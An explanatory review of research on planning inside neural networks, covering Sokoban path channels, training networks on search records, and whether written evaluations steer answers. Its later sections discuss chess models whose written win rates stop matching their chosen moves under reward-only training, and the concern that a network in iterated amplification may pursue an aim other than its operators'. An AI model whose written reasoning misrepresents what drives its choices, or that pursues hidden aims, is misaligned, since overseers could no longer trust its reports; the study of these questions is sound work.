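Du and Chung (2026) provide a partial check of Bush and colleagues' findings in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*. They gave groups of AI agents the trained Sokoban network and the research question, but not the earlier results. Over three runs, the groups recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings. They did better on the probes than on the interventions, and they missed the finding that plans grow from both ends. The check is not fully independent because Stephen Chung worked on both studies.

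### How a path grows across the board

Probes can detect a plan without showing how the network builds it. In *Interpreting learned search* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced much of that mechanism through the network's weights. They published a revised account as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026).

They inspected all 96 channels and classified 59 as *path channels*, which store future moves. In a "down" channel for boxes, a high activation on a square means the agent will push a box down from there. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can store two different pushes that will happen from the same square at different times.

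To test how much the network depends on this storage, the researchers replaced the activations in a group of channels with those the network would have computed from the previous position alone, with no memory of earlier steps. This lowered the solve rate by 57.6 percent for the 59 path channels and by 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. Group size does not explain the difference, because the same treatment of 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered the solve rate by 41.3 percent.

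They also edited the channels to change the agent's next action. The scores below are the share of edits that succeeded, with the probes from the 2024 study for comparison.

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next action over the whole board | 99.7% |
| Channels that mark the next action on the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Path channels for boxes and the agent together | 88.1% |
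| Path channels for boxes | 86.3% |
| Path channels for the agent | 53.2% |
| 2024 probe for box pushes | 82.5% |
| 2024 probe for agent moves | 20.7% |

The top two scores are unsurprising, since those channels sit just before the output. The score for box paths is more informative because it shows that the agent acts on the pushes it has stored. The channels for the agent's own path matter only when it is not pushing a box, but the test also included cases when it was.

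A small invented level shows how these channels produce a plan. A is the agent, B the box, T the target and # a wall. Walls also surround the board.

```
5  . A . . .
4  . B . . #
3  . . # # .
2  . . . T .
1  . . . . .
   a b c d e
```

The solution is to push the box down twice, walk around to its left side and push it right twice. That takes six moves and earns 10 + 1 − 0.6 = 10.4, ignoring discounting. Pushing the box right from b4 would be a mistake, because on d4 it would have walls to the right and below, and the agent could never move it again.

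The table follows the "down" and "right" channels for boxes, leaving out the other two directions.

| Stage | Active in "down" | Active in "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | b4 | b4, c2 |
| Extension | b4, b3 | b4, c4, d4, b2, c2 |
| Pruning | b4, b3 | b4 (weakly), b2, c2 |
| Selection | b4, b3 | b2, c2 |

At the start, the network's input layers activate both directions on the box's square. They also activate "right" on c2, because a push from there would put a box on the target.

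Convolutional kernels, small grids of weights that connect neighbouring squares, then extend these initial path segments. Forward kernels carry "down" from b4 to b3 and "right" from b4 to c4 and d4. Backward kernels carry "right" from c2 to b2. The path down from the box and the path back from the target now meet on b2. Other kernels add turns, but their weights are smaller, so the network tends to try straight lines first.

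The path to the right runs into the wall at e4. Walls produce negative activation, which spreads back along the path through d4 and c4 and weakens "right" on b4. The two directions on b4 also inhibit each other, so the stronger one, "down", suppresses what remains of "right". The channels for the agent's path copy the finished box path, shifted to the squares where the agent has to stand, and the next-action channels extract the first move.

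The researchers tested the pruning and the selection separately. In a larger level where the network normally backs out of a dead end, they made the negative activations at the wall positive, and the network's plan then went straight through the wall. In another level, they deleted the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, and two competing routes both stayed active. Four other networks trained from different random starting weights developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most also developed the competition between directions.

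### A goal, and a kind of value

In the example, "right" becomes active on c2 only because the target is on d2. If the target were elsewhere, the actor would build its plan from there instead, without retraining. The actor therefore represents where the boxes have to go and uses this to choose pushes long before any box arrives. The cheese-seeking network also represented a place, but the researchers who studied it did not show that it worked out routes and discarded those that failed.

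However, the targets are part of the input, as komi is in KataGo. Their positions vary from level to level, but the aim of putting boxes on them is built into the weights. If a new rule rewarded the agent for keeping boxes off the targets, the paths it plans would presumably still extend from the targets.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, by Taufeeque and colleagues, presents the network as a model organism (a simple example for study) of a mesa-optimizer, which is a learned model that searches internally for ways to achieve an objective of its own. The paper describes the activations of the path channels as the network's learned value function. Positive activation spreads from targets and negative activation from obstacles, much as the values of good and bad outcomes spread back through a search, and the network chooses the direction with the stronger activation.

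These activations select between paths, as the experiment with the deleted connections shows, but they match the return poorly. The researchers built a level with two routes to the target, 13 and 7 squares long, and started the network with all but the last two squares of each route drawn. The network chose the longer route, although the six extra pushes added at least 0.6 in step penalties. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter.

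The network seems to choose whichever path connects first, with some advantage for straight lines. Paths normally start growing at the same time, so the first to connect is usually the shortest. Connection speed is therefore a proxy for the return, and the experiment separated the two.

The network contains information about the return. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict the critic's output from a whole layer, and it accounted for 97.7 to 99.7 percent of the variation. But they found no sign of separate values for competing plans. The probe was probably counting the squares on the agent's planned route, since the number of steps largely determines the return. If the critic also counts squares, its estimate depends on the plan, and a successful probe for the return would not show how the network chose that plan.

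They concluded with low confidence that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. The later work weakens that conclusion by showing that the network can hold competing paths at once. But these paths compete square by square, and the network plans for each box separately. No activation is known to represent the value of a complete plan for all four boxes. In one level, the agent kept trying to put two boxes on the same target, a mistake that comparing complete plans by their return should prevent.

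Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say in the slides for their conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, that they found "sort of a value function". That description fits the evidence better than the paper's wording. The activations select among pieces of a plan, mostly by whether and how soon each piece connects a box to a target. Whether that makes the network a mesa-optimizer depends on how strictly one reads the requirement of an explicit objective. The network represents the targets explicitly, but its preference for short solutions is only a side effect of how paths grow.

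### Planning without a teacher

The DRC learned to plan from rewards, without a search to imitate. Finding a plan inside a network therefore does not prove that the network copied it from a search. Even Leela's policy network, which learned from recorded searches, may have developed its look-ahead without copying it from them.

The DRC's method also doesn't look much like AlphaZero's tree search, which never works backwards from a goal. A distilled network might likewise choose its teacher's moves by a different method that suits its own architecture. Guez and colleagues also trained DRC networks to imitate an expert's moves, but reported only how accurately the networks did so. Looking for path channels in networks trained this way, with no critic attached, would show whether imitation leads to the same kind of planning.

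The DRC's critic shares the actor's layers, so training the critic may have helped form the path channels. Researchers would need to train a DRC with separate actor and critic networks to rule this out.

Sokoban is also an unusually favourable case. Its goals are squares on the board, each push affects only neighbouring squares, and the DRC's kernels connect neighbouring squares. Checkmate in chess has no fixed location from which to build a path backwards. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a ResNet that plays Sokoban and in a DRC that plays a simplified Pac-Man, but they consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

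Even within Sokoban, the method is partly tuned to the training levels. With an output stage modified to accept larger boards, the network solved zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 but failed on larger ones, because activations fade along a long path. Multiplying the weights that maintain the paths by 1.2 let it solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25.

Taufeeque and colleagues' account of the mechanism is also incomplete. They could not label 21 of the 96 channels or explain when the agent switches from one box to another. Moving the agent's starting position by one square sometimes changes which plan it chooses, for reasons they could not connect to the best solution.

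## What changes when a network is trained on the steps of a search?

AlphaZero's policy targets record which moves a search preferred, but not why. In the queen-sacrifice position, they favour the queen move but leave out the forced mate and the values the search found, +1 for the sacrifice and −0.3 for the knight retreat. An engineer could train a network to write out the search, including these details, before it chooses a move.

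Researchers could then read and change the network's evaluations directly in the text, without probes or activation patching. For example, they could replace +1 with −1, let the network continue, and see whether it retreats the knight. If it still sacrificed the queen, the written evaluation would not be guiding its choice.

### Copying the steps

*Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning* (Yang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) trained networks to reproduce the intermediate steps of a planning program. In mazes, the program spreads out from the agent's square one step at a time until it reaches the goal, then traces the route back to find the first move. The researchers saved a map of the squares visited so far after each expansion. The network learned to predict each map from the one before and to read its move off the last one. In new 32-by-32 mazes, a network trained only on the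 moves never reached the goal, although it had succeeded in nearly all its training mazes. The network trained on the maps did well in new mazes.

Those maps show places and directions, not values. Yang and colleagues also copied an AlphaZero-style tree search in five small video games, but they kept only the best line of play because a full search tree was hard to write down. The network predicts an image of the end of that line, then predicts the actions backwards from there to the present. It scored higher than a network trained by ordinary imitation when the games became random or harder. Its training data included the consequences of the chosen move, but no evaluations and nothing about the rejected moves.

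In *Beyond A\** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024), each line of the search record contains a position and two numbers, the steps taken so far and an estimate of the steps remaining. The search, A\*, always explores the position with the lowest sum of these numbers, so the record shows what the search is minimizing. In Sokoban, the estimate was the total distance from the boxes to their nearest targets.

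A transformer that wrote this record and then a plan solved 90.8 percent of new Sokoban levels optimally, while one of the same size that wrote only the plan solved 86.8 percent optimally. Lehnert and colleagues then trained the first transformer to write shorter records. They had it attempt each training level 32 times and replaced the original record with the shortest attempt if that attempt was shorter than the original and ended in an optimal plan. After three rounds, the transformer, called Searchformer, solved 93.7 percent of the levels optimally, with records 26.8 percent shorter than those of A*. Lehnert and colleagues say it no longer imitates A*. The selection checked only the length of the record and the quality of the plan, so a record with wrong cost estimates could have passed.

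Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, deliberately left evaluations out of the training text. The task was Countdown, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. To make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44, for example, a player can subtract 44 from 74 and 24 from 36, then subtract the second result from the first. The text records 500,000 searches by simple programs, including dead ends and returns to earlier positions. Only 57 percent of the searches reached the target. The programs chose branches using rough measures of closeness to the target, which the researchers omitted in the hope that the network would develop its own measures and improve them.

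A network trained on these searches solved 51 percent of new problems, while one trained only on perfect solutions solved 26 percent. The pattern was similar for target numbers that had never occurred in training, which suggests that the network uses the target number in a general way. A similar test would have been useful for komi in KataGo. Further training for correct answers added 5 or 6 percentage points, depending on the method. The method that also accounted for search length made the network's searches less like those of the original programs.

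In *TSLM*, Kim, Doo and Seo (2026) also train a language model on complete search trees, including failed attempts. They add special symbols for the branches so that the model can extend one branch without including the irrelevant ones.

### From board games to language models

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) compares a search that runs outside a network with one that the network writes out as text. The network, a transformer, takes a position as text, lists moves with an estimated chance of winning for each, and then outputs the move it selects. It learned its estimates from game engines, like the chess transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's evaluations.

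In the outside version, a separate program runs a Monte Carlo tree search and calls the network for each new position. The program calculates the priors (move probabilities) from the network's estimates, so they depend on evaluations by design. With 2,000 simulations per move, the search raised the network's chess rating by 340 points.

Schultz and colleagues turned search trees into text and trained the network on them so that it could carry out the search itself. The network evaluates the available moves, plays out the most promising ones, evaluates the resulting positions and uses the results to update its estimates of the first moves. It produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6 percent of test positions, and it played better when the trees were larger. In one example, it first rated a move to d6 highest, but after looking one move further it chose a capture on g6, the only winning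 move.

The network may well have changed its move because of the values it had written. But a longer text also gives a network more computation before it answers, so better play from larger trees does not show that the written values caused the improvement. The final move in the training data could also differ from the one the estimates favored, because Schultz and colleagues trained the network to finish with the engine's chosen move to prevent aimless play in won positions.

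Later work uses search records to teach general-purpose language models. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, mention ASTRO (2025), which trains a model on tree searches retold in ordinary language. They trained programs on four small board games by self-play, then turned the programs' searches into explanations of the chosen move, an alternative and a likely reply. The search results determine which moves appear in the explanation, but it describes only what happens on the board and omits the search's values.

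In the method that worked best, the model wrote its own answers, while a frozen copy that could see the explanation supplied a target for each next word. For a model with 4 billion parameters, this raised the win rate in unfamiliar games from 15 to 45 percent and the average score on six mathematics tests from 24.1 to 36.6. Training the model to copy the explanations raised the win rate only to 20 percent. Much of the benefit did not require a search. Answers based on a simple rule-following player raised the win rate to 35 percent and the mathematics score to 33.9.

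### Does the written evaluation steer the answer?

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether the content of a search record matters. They trained transformers on A* records of mazes and built a program that checks every step of a record. They also trained transformers on swapped records, which paired each maze and its correct solution with the record of a search through a different maze. The table shows the results for one type of maze, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions.

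| Training | Mazes solved | Correct solutions with a valid record |
|---|---|---|
| Correct records | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Correct records, then reinforcement learning | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| Swapped records | 89.1% | 0% |
| Swapped records, then reinforcement learning | 98.5% | 0% |

On another type of maze, the transformer trained on correct records solved 79.9 percent, the one trained on swapped records solved 83.3 percent, and one trained on solutions alone solved 10 percent. Writing a record therefore helps even if the record has nothing to do with the maze. Valmeekam and colleagues also found a gap between correct solutions and valid records in the original Searchformer.

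This does not show that a network trained on correct records ignores them. A swapped record does not help the network find the solution, so the network must learn to use the maze itself. When the researchers swapped only a small share of the records, accuracy fell and recovered only as the share grew. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness, but accuracy should also fall at first if networks rely on records that are usually right. The validity test is strict, since one illegal step invalidates a record of thousands of symbols. Reinforcement learning also does not always make records worse, as about 98 percent remained valid on the other type of maze.

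In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured whether a language model follows its own written evaluations in chess. They first trained it to imitate analyses that give three candidate moves, a win rate for each, and a conclusion. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding either the final move alone or both the move and the accuracy of the written claims. The table gives results for a model with 8 billion parameters. The error in its win rates is on a scale from 0 to 1.

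| Training | Finds the best move | Average error in win rates | Chooses its highest-rated move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 21.2% | 0.310 | 96.1% |
| Then rewards for the move | 53.4% | 0.452 | 72.1% |
| Then rewards for the move and the claims | 53.6% | 0.218 | 97.8% |

When only the move earned a reward, the model chose better moves while its written evaluations became worse, and its moves departed from those evaluations in more than a quarter of positions. At least part of its improvement must therefore have come from something other than the written win rates. In an example from *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), another chess model trained by reinforcement learning discusses moving its king to f2 and making better use of its rooks, then plays a move from b2 to b3 instead.

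Rewarding the claims restored the agreement, but a model could produce the same agreement by settling on a move before writing anything and then giving that move the highest win rate.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, had language models play four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board. For three of the models, they deleted parts of the written reasoning and had the model choose its move again. When they deleted the conclusion and all the analysis of the chosen move, the move changed in 32 to 60 percent of turns, depending on the model. When they deleted the conclusion and the longest analysis of another move, it changed in at most 1.2 percent.

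The models hardly used their deeper look-ahead. When Chen and colleagues restored only the passages about the chosen move and its immediate consequences, the move changed in fewer than 5 percent of turns. Restoring the passages about later moves made almost no further difference. However, the researchers used ready-made models rather than training their own on search records. The deletions also removed the candidate move along with its evaluation, so they do not show which of the two mattered.

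*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a test on 10 problems that a model could solve without written reasoning. When the researchers supplied a complete but wrong line of reasoning, the model gave the wrong answer every time. The supplied text stopped just before the final answer, so the model may have copied a result already in it.

Researchers could test the evaluations alone by keeping every move in the text and swapping two of the values. In the queen-sacrifice record, a value of −0.3 would contradict the checkmate written beside it, so quiet moves with no obvious outcome would make a fairer test. If the network compares its written values, it should switch to the other move. Existing studies mostly measure how well networks reproduce a search and how much they gain from doing so. They provide little direct evidence that the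 written evaluations affect the answer.

### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification is a proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano for training AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge. Whether a copy keeps the original's aims is central to the proposal, because training alternates between a slow system that deliberates and a fast network that learns to imitate it. The slow system might be a person who splits a question into parts and gives each part to a copy of the current network. A new network then learns to produce the combined answer in one pass, and copies of it help the person in the next round.

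*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) compares capability amplification to AlphaGo Zero, where tree search is the slow system and the policy learns to bypass it. The method is attractive because nobody has to write a reward function that captures everything people care about. But it is safe only if deliberation and imitation both preserve alignment, by which Christiano means that a system is trying to do what its operators want.

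Christiano's definition allows for honest mistakes. By analogy, a Go network that was trying to win but misjudged a ring would still have the right aim. A chess network that preferred safe moves whether or not they won would have the wrong one. Christiano is concerned with worst-case as well as average behaviour, because one sufficiently bad failure on an unusual input could do irreversible damage. *Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance* (2018) discusses searching for inputs that make a network fail, inspecting its internals and formally verifying its behaviour. Christiano also names worst-case failures as one of the most likely reasons that alignment with current methods might be impossible.

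The main objection is that imitation may not preserve the aim. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, argues in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) that training a system for a desired behaviour can give it unwanted properties too. A network could match the slow system's answers in training and still pursue a different aim in new situations. The next round would use copies of that network as helpers.

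If the fast network also wrote out the deliberation, people could at least compare its reasons with its answers. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that rewarding answers alone would make this comparison less reliable, and that rewarding accurate reasons could help. But they used Stockfish to check the accuracy of win rates, and Christiano designed iterated amplification for questions where no such engine exists. Training would have to rely on the slow system's own evaluations instead, and the fast network would learn any errors in them.
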